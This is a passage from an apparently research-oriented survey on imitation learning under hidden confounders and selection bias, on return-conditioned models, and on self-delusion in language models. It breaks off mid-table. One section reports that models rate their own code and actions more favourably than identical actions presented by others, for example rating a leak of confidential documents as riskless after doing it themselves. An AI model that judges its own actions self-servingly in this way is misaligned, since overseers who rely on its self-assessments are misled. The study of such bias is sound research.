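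They split mathematical web pages into short passages and asked GPT-4o-mini, a larger language model, to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each passage. They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the original text and these thoughts, which were enclosed in special markers. The table shows its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. All the models trained on about 8 billion tokens (pieces of text), and all but the second used the same 480 million tokens of original text.

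| Training text | Accuracy on MATH |
| --- | --- |
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of original text, without repetition | 11.2% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so its use alone doesn't explain the last improvement. Accuracy fell to 22.4% when the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages instead of pairing them with the text they explained. It fell to 20.3% when the trained model had to reason in ordinary text instead of between the markers.

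In a second experiment, the small model learned to write its own thoughts after an initial set from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage, it generated four candidate thoughts and chose one at random with weights

p(Z, X) / q(Z | X),

where p is the model's probability for the thought and text together, and q is its probability of proposing that thought after seeing the text. These weights favour thoughts that are plausible in advance and make the text likely. Ruan and colleagues then trained a new model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. Performance improved over at least three rounds.

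These gains suggest that a model can usefully reconstruct hidden reasoning when the steps follow from knowledge it has or can learn. The hidden information may instead be a fact that the writer observed. A model can use the advice in the archived repair chats to infer what the engineer saw, but for a new customer it would again have to invent the observation. Ruan and colleagues did not test this case, and their mathematical problems contain all the information needed for the answer.

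### Comparison of the methods

Methods for handling noise can work from recordings alone, but only if we know how the noise behaves. Methods for handling privileged information need that information to be inferable from how the environment responds, and they usually also need some interaction.

| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResiduIL and DoubIL (Swamy and colleagues) | Additive noise that affects two successive actions; no privileged information | Recordings; DoubIL also needs a simulator | Longer noise; disturbances that reflect the demonstrator's knowledge |
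| DML-IL (Shao and colleagues) | Additive noise with a known maximum duration; history that reveals the context | Recordings | Duration set too low; weak instruments; self-delusion while the context is uncertain |
| Search for a valid instrument (*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*) | Additive noise of limited duration, with some non-Gaussian noise in linear systems | Recordings; a simulator is optional | Linear systems with only Gaussian noise; noise whose pattern changes over time; privileged information |
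| Inference of Θ from the dynamics (Vuorio and colleagues) | Fixed Θ that affects the dynamics and shows in the demonstrations | Recordings and exploration; very long, varied recordings can be enough | Θ that affects only goals or tastes; irreversible mistakes |
| Proxy variables (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos) | Proxies that distinguish the possible contexts | Recordings that include rewards | Uninformative proxies; context that strongly affects the next state |
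| Latent thoughts (Ruan and colleagues) | Reasoning that the model can reconstruct from the text | Text and an initial set of thoughts from another model | Facts that the writer observed and the model cannot |

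## Whether conditioning on success picks out the good agents

All these methods assume the recordings are a fair sample of what the demonstrators did. But many archives keep only the attempts that worked, and many users ask a model trained on a full archive for successful behaviour. In both cases, the model imitates demonstrators given that they succeeded. This favours skilled demonstrators, but also lucky ones and those who had information the model lacks.

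A single success can be weak evidence of skill. Suppose half the demonstrators are skilled and succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. Then 55% of successful attempts come from skilled demonstrators. Even five successes in a row raise the probability that a demonstrator is skilled only to 71%.

### Selection without a common cause

The archive of travellers who chose a road by tossing a coin contained a false correlation without any common cause. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) explain in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* how such selection bias differs from confounding. Selection bias arises when the action, the outcome or their causes influence whether a case enters the archive. Randomising the action removes confounding but not selection bias, because selection happens later. Selection can also rarely be detected from the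 data.

Their main theorem is that the archive alone determines the true P(y | x) if and only if S is independent of Y given X. Suppose an archive keeps 90% of the trips on one road and 20% of those on the other, regardless of outcome. It still gives the correct success rate for each road. If the archive instead keeps 90% of successes and 10% of failures, an action that works half the time appears to work 90% of the time. A complete archive of an action that does work 90% of the time would look the same, so no amount of archive data can distinguish the two cases.

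When selection into the archive depends only on the outcome, the archive preserves the odds ratio between two actions, which is the odds of success for one divided by the odds for the other. Suppose two actions succeed 80% and 50% of the time, which gives odds of 4 and 1. An archive with all the successes and a tenth of the failures shows odds of 40 and 10. Both are ten times too high, but their ratio is still 4. If the archive drops every failure, the ratio can't be recovered.

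Data from outside the archive can sometimes repair the bias. Suppose a set of variables C, such as age and income, makes S independent of Y once X and C are known. If a census provides P(c | x) for the whole population, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x), summed over c.

To recover the effect of an intervention, the extra variables must also block any confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues call the combined requirement the selection-backdoor criterion. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) gives a corresponding criterion for experiments. None of this helps when the archive keeps only successes, because S is then the outcome itself and no other variable can separate the two.

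### Goals as selection variables

Recordings usually omit the demonstrator's goal. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, argue that such a goal is a selection variable, not a confounder. In their example, someone can go for a picnic or to the cinema. Shopping and driving to the park bring about the picnic, so the arrows run from state and action to goal (s → g ← a). The weather influences what people do, but their actions don't change the weather, so the arrows run from weather to state and action (s ← c → a).

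They look for three patterns in the data. State and action should be dependent given the current goal. The current goal should carry information about the next action, even given the next goal. Finally, the current goal should not help predict the next state, given the current state and action. They find all three in 100 simulated drives along two routes.

The last pattern is close to the test for a harmless hidden variable. The dependence between state and action is weaker evidence, because the diagrams have no direct arrow from state to action. If a driver steers by looking at the road, that arrow exists, and state and action would be dependent whatever the hidden variable was.

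Qiu and colleagues used their theory to divide demonstrations into subtasks. In a simulated kitchen, an imitator trained with these subtasks beat three other methods on new combinations of familiar steps. The method can't yet handle confounders and selection together. In their diagram, the goal also depends only on state and action. In many tasks, reaching a goal depends on chance too, so choosing recordings in which the goal was reached also selects for luck.

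### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used conditioning on results to control a model. The model is trained to predict each action from the past states and actions and the return still to come, which is the total reward over the rest of the episode. The user then enters a high return, and the model predicts the actions of agents who earned that much. On Atari games and other tasks, it matched or beat leading methods for learning from recordings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later method that uses a small network instead of a transformer and does about as well on most standard tasks, which suggests that the conditioning matters more than the architecture.

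By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned its training data perfectly chooses actions with probability

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where R is the requested return. An action becomes more likely if it often led to exactly that return, whatever else it led to.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Half the demonstrators choose each, so they earn 3 on average. Only gamblers ever earn 10, so a model conditioned on a reward of 10 always gambles, and it earns 1 on average. More data won't help, because everyone who earned 10 did gamble. The model would still gamble if only one demonstrator in a thousand had done so.

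The winning and losing gamblers did exactly the same thing, so none was more skilled than another, and there is no hidden common cause. Requesting 10 selects the winners, for whom the gamble always succeeded. As with the prize and the frog, the model's forecast is correct for the selected recordings but wrong for its own actions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that when chance affects outcomes, conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail of returns over actions with a high average. In games, the luck can be a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier remedy that replaces the recorded return with the return against a worst-case opponent. This value is accurate only if the game's transitions involve no chance.

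### Separating luck from choice

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove which requests a return-conditioned model can reliably fulfil. Given unlimited data, it can do so if and only if

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, request fulfilled).

In other words, knowing that an episode fulfilled the request must not help predict how the world responded. A request for the safe action meets this condition, but a request for a return of 10 does not, because learning that the return was 10 raises the probability that the gamble had succeeded from 0.1 to 1.

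Their method, ESPER, looks for descriptions of episodes that pass:

1. Sort the recordings into clusters. One network learns to predict the agent's actions from the cluster, while the training penalises clusters that help another network predict the next state.
2. Estimate the average return of each cluster.
3. Train the imitator on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the example above, the gambles would form a cluster with an average of 1 and the safe actions a cluster with an average of 5. A request for 5 then produces the safe action, and no cluster has an average of 10.

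Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on every task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A simple gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

They point out that most benchmarks for learning from recordings involve little or no chance, which had concealed the problem.

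Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, condition the imitator on a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. They require z to carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action already provide:

I(rₜ; z | history, aₜ) = 0 and I(sₜ₊₁; z | history, aₜ) = 0,

where I is mutual information. The code can therefore describe what the agent will do, but not how lucky it will be. A separate network estimates the average return for each code, and the imitator uses the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, without approximation errors, the imitator earns the estimated return on average.

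The proof assumes that each action is as likely to lead to a given result in the recordings as when the imitator takes it. This holds when luck is the only problem, but not when the demonstrators knew something the imitator doesn't. In the example of the prize and the frog, the estimated return would be that of a certain win, so the remedy for luck doesn't prevent self-delusion.

### When a request for success works

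Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which the original method is reliable. Let an episode have H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their theorem assumes that:

- at least a share α of the recordings from each starting state earned the requested return;
- each action has its usual result except with probability at most ε;
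- the user lowers the request by each reward as it arrives.

The model's average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

With H = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing. If there is no randomness and the recordings include the best achievable return, requesting that return produces optimal behaviour.

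A more modest request sometimes solves the luck problem. A model asked for 5 in the earlier example takes the safe action, but the user has to know that 5 is the right number. In another example from Yang and colleagues, no request works. One arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the demonstrators pull the better arm only a tenth of the time. Both arms are equally common among the pulls that paid (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a model asked for 1 pulls each half the time. A request for 0 is worse, since nearly all the failures came from the bad arm. Yang and colleagues tested this case with 1,000 recorded pulls. Return conditioning and cloning from successes alone both left the imitator pulling the two arms about equally often, while their method came close to the best possible result.

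Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, success may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task where conditioning on a useful return takes about 10^(H/2) recordings for an episode of H steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. Conditioning on return also can't generally combine the good parts of different recordings. If one demonstrator reaches a crossroads by a good route and leaves by a bad one, and another does the reverse, neither recording has a high return. Methods that estimate the value of each step can join the two good halves.

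Value-based methods beat return conditioning on most of the simulated robot datasets tested. Return conditioning did well on a small set of good human demonstrations, where the value-based methods were less stable.

### How much imitating success can improve a policy

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what conditioning on success achieves if it doesn't find the best policy. The analysis treats success as a yes-or-no event and assumes an imitator that exactly reproduces the actions from successful episodes. Russo proves that such an imitator never has a lower success rate than the original policy. In a one-step problem,

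new success rate = old rate × (1 + V / old rate²),

where V is the variance of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often the original policy takes each action. Russo calls the fraction V / old rate² "action-influence". In longer tasks, the relative improvement from any state is at least the action-influence there.

In the slot-machine example, the demonstrators succeed 18% of the time and the action-influence is 1.78, so the imitator succeeds 50% of the time. It pulls each arm equally often, as Yang and colleagues found, but it still does much better than the demonstrators. In Russo's example, the demonstrators pull two arms equally often, and the arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

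The action-influence also equals the χ² divergence between the old and new policies, so a small change in the policy means a small improvement. A developer can therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the two policies on the successful recordings, without running new episodes.

The guarantee applies only to the event that counts as success. In the example of the safe action and the gamble, conditioning on a return of 10 raises the success rate from 5% to 10% but lowers the average return from 3 to 1. If success means a return of at least 5, the imitator takes the safe action 91% of the time and earns 4.64 on average. Russo also warns that a threshold on the return can produce a larger improvement, but in the wrong objective.

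### The expectation of later mistakes

Conditioning on success can also undervalue a good action because past agents who took it made mistakes afterwards. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. A heart in the first round gives a 1/2 chance of winning, whatever follows. Any other sequence loses.

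Suppose the training data comes from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only if they choose two more, which happens a quarter of the time. Those who start with a heart win half the time. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because every winner who started with a diamond played diamonds to the end. The hidden variable is the policy that chooses the later cards. The model's first choice reflects how the random players would continue, even though the model itself would continue perfectly.

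A few experts in the data make little difference. If one player in a hundred always plays three diamonds, the probability that the first play is a diamond rises only from 33% to 35%.

The remedy is to let the model play, retrain it on the games it wins, and repeat. After the first round of conditioning, opening with a diamond always wins in the model's own games, and opening with a heart wins half the time. Each further round therefore doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond.

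| Rounds of conditioning on success | Probability of a diamond first | Probability of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning of this kind converges to an optimal policy. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and a fixed starting state. The reward must be 0 or 1 and depend only on the final state and action, and the original policy must give every action nonzero probability in every state. The proof also assumes each round of conditioning is exact, which in practice would require unlimited games.

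Convergence can be slow. In a one-step problem, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to

P₀(a) × P(success | a)ᵏ,

where P₀ is the original policy. With success rates of 90% and 10%, as in the slot-machine example, the imitator chooses the better arm 99% of the time after three rounds. With Russo's rates of 50.5% and 49.5%, this takes about 230 rounds. The theorem also doesn't correct a badly chosen definition of success. If only a return of 10 counts, the optimal policy in this sense is to gamble.

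### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea by training a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. In each of two rounds, they conditioned it on winning, had it play against an opponent that moved at random, and trained it further on 10,000 of these games. The table gives average scores over four repetitions of the experiment, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

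| Model conditioned on winning | Score when moving first | Score when moving second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 0.7125 | 0.6150 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 |

Most of the improvement came from the first round. The model also improved at moving second, even though it moved first in all the games used for further training.

The measure of incoherence, which compares the model's choices with and without conditioning on a win, did not fall steadily. When the model moved first, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which predicts a decline only in the limit, but it leaves open whether greater coherence caused the better scores. The original data included every possible game once, whereas random play produces a particular five-move game 24 times as often as a particular nine-move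 game. Further training therefore also taught the model how its actual opponent behaved, which could also explain the better scores. Training a comparison model on random players' games against the same opponent would help separate the two explanations.

### What a success filter leaves out

Developers of language models now often train on successful attempts alone. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) records agents reconstructing programs, keeps a recording only if the final program passes a strict test, and trains a model to predict every action in it. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) discards expert solutions with wrong final answers because imitating them would conflict with the reward. It takes its examples of failure from the model's own attempts, which better reflect the model's current weaknesses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives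 another reason to discard failures: training that lowers the probability of failed attempts can become unstable, while imitating successes is stable.

Russo notes that text generation by itself involves no environmental luck, since each chosen word is added to the text. A filter can still let lucky guesses through. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions in a four-option test and guesses the rest. It gets 62.5% right, and a fifth of the answers that pass the filter are guesses. If the model words its guesses as confidently as the answers it knows, it then trains on confident guesses that are always right. If the filter also counts "I don't know" as a failure, it removes every example of admitting ignorance.

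The main thing missing from a filtered archive is how often the same actions failed. A developer who has recorded how often each action occurred before filtering can recover the comparison between actions from

P(a | success) / P(a) = P(success | a) / P(success).

In the slot-machine example, the better arm accounts for half the successes but only a tenth of the pulls, a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The other arm's ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so the better arm is nine times as likely to pay out, even though both arms have the same number of successes. Keeping a known random share of the failures would also show this difference.

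These corrections describe how well the actions worked for the demonstrators. If the demonstrators had hidden knowledge, a success filter can make the imitator worse than plain cloning. Suppose one of ten boxes contains a prize, and a lottery ticket wins the same prize half the time. The demonstrators know which box is right. Half of them open it, and the others take a ticket. An imitator that clones all of them has to guess the box, so it wins 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5). Boxes account for two thirds of the successes, so an imitator trained only on successes opens a box two thirds of the time and wins 23% of the time. Russo's guarantee doesn't apply, because the demonstrators chose using information that the imitator lacks.

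The same filter helps when applied to the imitator's own attempts, if the prize is placed at random each time. As in the padlock experiment, the imitator's choices then don't depend on hidden knowledge. Boxes now win only a tenth of the time, so they become rarer among the successes. The imitator wins 39% of the time after one round of retraining and 47% after two, close to the 50% it would get by always taking the ticket.

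## Whether language models show the failure, and what training does to it

Developers now routinely train language models on the models' own attempts, which should make them less prone to self-delusion if they behave like the padlock model. But the padlock and bandit models were small, and researchers built those games to produce the failure. Studies of real language models show clearly that a model's earlier words can make its later errors more likely, though the reason is much less clear.

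### Errors that grow from an early answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied what ChatGPT and GPT-4 did after committing to an answer too early. The test used three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first, the question was whether a number was prime, and it always was. In the second, it was whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, it was whether one could fly from one city to another using a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, which was never possible. Each question takes several steps to work out, but both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first word more than 95% of the time. On average, ChatGPT was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%.

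After giving a wrong answer, the models always produced a justification for it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and factored it as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. When shown their own false claims separately, ChatGPT labelled 67% of them false and GPT-4 labelled 87% false. Telling the models to reason step by step eliminated the errors about senators and reduced the error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a false claim that it could identify as false when shown it separately.

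These models are long out of date. The test also had limits. Every question in a set had the same answer, so GPT-4's score, far below the 50% expected from guessing, reflects a bias towards one answer. Checking a claim is also easier than producing a true one. Still, the results show that the false claims were not simply due to gaps in knowledge.

In a later experiment, described in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers directly controlled the share of errors in the model's past answers by replacing them with artificial ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

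Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Models did worse as errors in the history increased, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers call this decline self-conditioning. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, were unaffected even when every past answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning may simply be good imitation. Suppose a tenth of writers are careless and get 30% of sums wrong, while the rest get 1% wrong. A model that imitates this mixture starts with an error rate of 3.9%. After one error, the probability that it is imitating a careless writer rises to 77%, and its predicted error rate rises to 23%. As with the tea and coffee drinkers, the model then matches the mixture of people in its training data, although the user wanted correct sums. The experiment puts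 the dictionary in the prompt, so nothing relevant is hidden from the model. It therefore doesn't test whether a model acts as if it has knowledge it lacks.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a simple counter under conditions in which they failed to keep the running sum. The counter only requires adding 1 at each step, while the running sum requires finding a number and adding it.

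### The same error in the user's message

If a model gives special weight to its own words, it should respond differently to the same mistake when someone else makes it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui's measure, the "blind spot", is

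1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. One model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but when the claim appeared in the model's own answer, the model ended its response without correcting it.

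Under Ortega and colleagues' corrected rule, a model would discount its own words as evidence and keep the user's. These models were much more likely to override the user's words than their own. However, the comparison changes the task as well as the speaker, since a model replies to a user's message but continues its own half-finished answer. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to the effect of conversational role.

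The blind spot also depends on planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In common collections of instructions and answers, the median example contains none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median examples contain 30 and 170 of these words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot across models by 89%, so the models could often correct themselves without further training.

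### Models that judge their own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same answer where it produced the action, or in its next answer. Since the action stayed the same, a model's general inability to spot a certain kind of error can't explain the difference in ratings between conditions.

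Most models rated their actions more favourably when the conversation presented those actions as their own. In one experiment, software tests established which code changes worked. The probability that a randomly chosen working change got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.89 when the model rated its code in the answer that contained it, and 0.92 when it did so in the next answer. In a test with insecure code, one model was five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

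Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Changes this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten, which is evidence against the idea that the models are lenient because they believe they took the action. In the coding tests, the bias was also much weaker when the researchers placed another model's code in the rating model's earlier turn. The full effect appeared only when the text was in the model's own earlier turn and the model had generated it.

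Self-delusion could explain part of this. People usually test code before submitting it, so its submission is evidence that it works. A model that has submitted untested code might likewise infer from its own submission that the code works. But it is unclear why this inference should depend on the model having generated the exact text. Khullar and colleagues suspect that the model recognises its own answer, but they don't identify the mechanism.

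### An experiment that would separate the explanations

People rarely contradict themselves within a few sentences, so a model that predicts human text well will tend to defend a wrong answer it has already given, whether or not it infers that the writer had good grounds for that answer.

Another explanation is exposure bias, which *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes as the drift that occurs because a model learned to continue correct text but must later continue its own. It is the language-model version of the covariate shift that DAgger was designed to correct. On this account, the model goes wrong after an error because it has had little practice continuing text that contains errors, and what the original writers knew doesn't matter.

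To separate these explanations, researchers could vary what the writers knew while keeping their text the same. They could fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of transcripts of the two-box game. In both sets, players choose each box half the time, and the host then reports what was inside. In one set, the players have glimpsed the prize, though the transcripts never mention it, and they find the prize 90% of the time. In the other, they guess and find it 50% of the time.

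Each model then plays new games, in which it chooses a box itself and predicts the host's report. The correct probability of a prize is 0.5 for both models. If they treat their own choices as evidence, the first will predict 0.9 and the second 0.5. Exposure bias can't explain this difference, because both models have seen every opening equally often. A preference for consistency can't explain it either, because the host, not the player, reports the result. Repeating the test after each stage of training would show which stage removes the error. None of the language-model studies described so far varied what the writers knew.

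### Why training on a model's own outputs should help

When a model generates its own attempts, its choices can't depend on facts hidden from it. If the world then responds, the model can learn what its own choices predict, as the padlock model did. Training on these attempts also lets it practise recovering from its mistakes, which addresses exposure bias.

Reinforcement learning can teach recovery by rewarding correct final answers. Suppose a model retracts a wrong first answer only 2% of the time, because the people who wrote its training text usually removed their mistakes before publishing. If it must retract a wrong first answer to reach a correct final one, every rewarded attempt that starts with a wrong answer will include a retraction. Rewarding those attempts makes retractions more common.

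This may still leave the model's forecasts uncorrected. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) notes that post-training typically trains only the assistant's outputs. An assistant that is rewarded but never trained to predict tool outputs or users' replies therefore lacks the direct correction that the padlock model got from the lock. It may learn to check an answer before relying on it, yet still be overconfident in its guesses when it can't check.

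The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Tsui found small or even negative blind spots in them, but some had learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning, so training on a model's own outputs isn't always necessary. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking prevented self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models less toward continuing the text and more toward succeeding at the task, or the models may have relied less on earlier turns because the reasoning from those turns was no longer in their context. Removing the earlier history also helped non-thinking models, which supports the second explanation.

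Reasoning models still follow their current reasoning closely. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid that it could see in full. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision and made the model choose an action immediately, its action followed the inserted text.

### Direct comparisons of base and post-trained models

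G. and Lindsey compared a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its post-trained version. They measured how uncertain each was about the next token while reading answers by itself and by other models. Their measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible next tokens v.

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and larger when many tokens are plausible. The post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B had lower entropy on its own answers than on answers by four other models. The base version showed no such gap on the same texts. In a test of five post-trained models on one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own. The difference was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

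They then followed OLMo-3 32B through its training. The difference first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning made it larger. The first two methods did not use the model's own current outputs, so a model can learn to respond differently to its own text without on-policy training.

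Part of the mechanism involves surprise. If the last token had probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. G. and Lindsey found that the next change in entropy roughly follows

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β,

where H and H′ are the entropies before and after the token, and a and β are fitted constants. A token sampled from the model has an average surprise of exactly H. In the base model β is near zero, so a token of average surprise leaves the entropy about the same. In the post-trained model β is strongly negative when it answers in chat format, so even a token of average surprise makes the model more certain.

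Post-trained models can also report that someone else wrote part of their answer. Llama-3.1-70B did so with probability 0.56 to 0.99 in five subject areas, which the researchers chose because detection worked there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when an experimenter puts a word into a model's answer, the model typically describes the word as an accident.

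A model that can tell its own words from others' has information it needs to discount its own words as evidence, but these tests don't show that it discounts them. Lower entropy may just mean that the model can predict what it is about to write. Post-training can also make forecasts worse. In the coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues, the post-trained model was the one that expected the flip to favour the task it preferred. Comparing how base and post-trained models update their beliefs after their own guesses would be more informative than comparing their entropies.

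### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Fine-tuning can introduce its own hidden confounder. When an annotator looks up an obscure fact, the training example contains a confident answer but not the search that justified it. If the model has already learned the fact, the example trains it to state what it has learned, but otherwise the example may train it to answer confidently about facts it hasn't learned.

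Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of unfamiliar facts in a training set of questions and answers. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of the damage. These results fit the idea that the model learned to answer regardless of what it knew, although new facts might also have interfered with its memory of old ones.

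Grading can encourage the same habit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main existing benchmarks are scored, because adding separate tests for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place.

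### A teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy self-distillation, the student is a language model and the teacher is usually a frozen copy of the same model that also sees privileged information, such as a worked solution. Robert and Qader describe the standard procedure:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the solution and the student's answer. At each position, it gives a probability for every possible next token but writes nothing itself.
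3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's. A cap limits the influence of any one token.

This resembles counterfactual teaching. It needs no larger model, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. In the paper that introduced the method, accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 36.7% to 43.9% within 50 training steps. Robert and Qader warn that such a competition has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by over three percentage points.

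*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) examines where the teacher's advantage is lost. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 12 attempts, the teacher succeeded in 64% of new attempts when given the solution and 1% without it. The solution also helped teachers recover after a student's error. But when asked whether an incorrect partial answer was correct so far, teachers with the solution recognised the error only 13% to 26% of the time.

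The students gained little from their teachers' access to the solution. In the setting that produced the largest improvements, the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not. Students whose teachers saw only the problem did better than students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points at the three model sizes. The smallest difference could be due to chance. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that most of the improvement came from transferring the teacher's thinking habits to a student that answers without thinking mode.

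Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, gave teachers six versions of the privileged information for each of 5,319 problems, from the final answer alone to a complete reasoning trace. They tested all students in thinking mode. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student improved by 1.8 points when its teacher had no privileged information, by 1.7 when the teacher had a wrong answer, and by 3.1 when the teacher had a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no privileged information was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six versions.

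The gain from the complete trace was clearer in a different model, SmolLM3-3B, at 2 points after 50 training steps. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students were worse than the original model, though the trace made the decline smaller.

### Accuracy, length and expressed doubt

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) varied whether the student and teacher used thinking mode. All the teachers saw the solution. The table gives averages for three sizes of Qwen3, before and after training.

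| Student in training | Teacher | Student when tested | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
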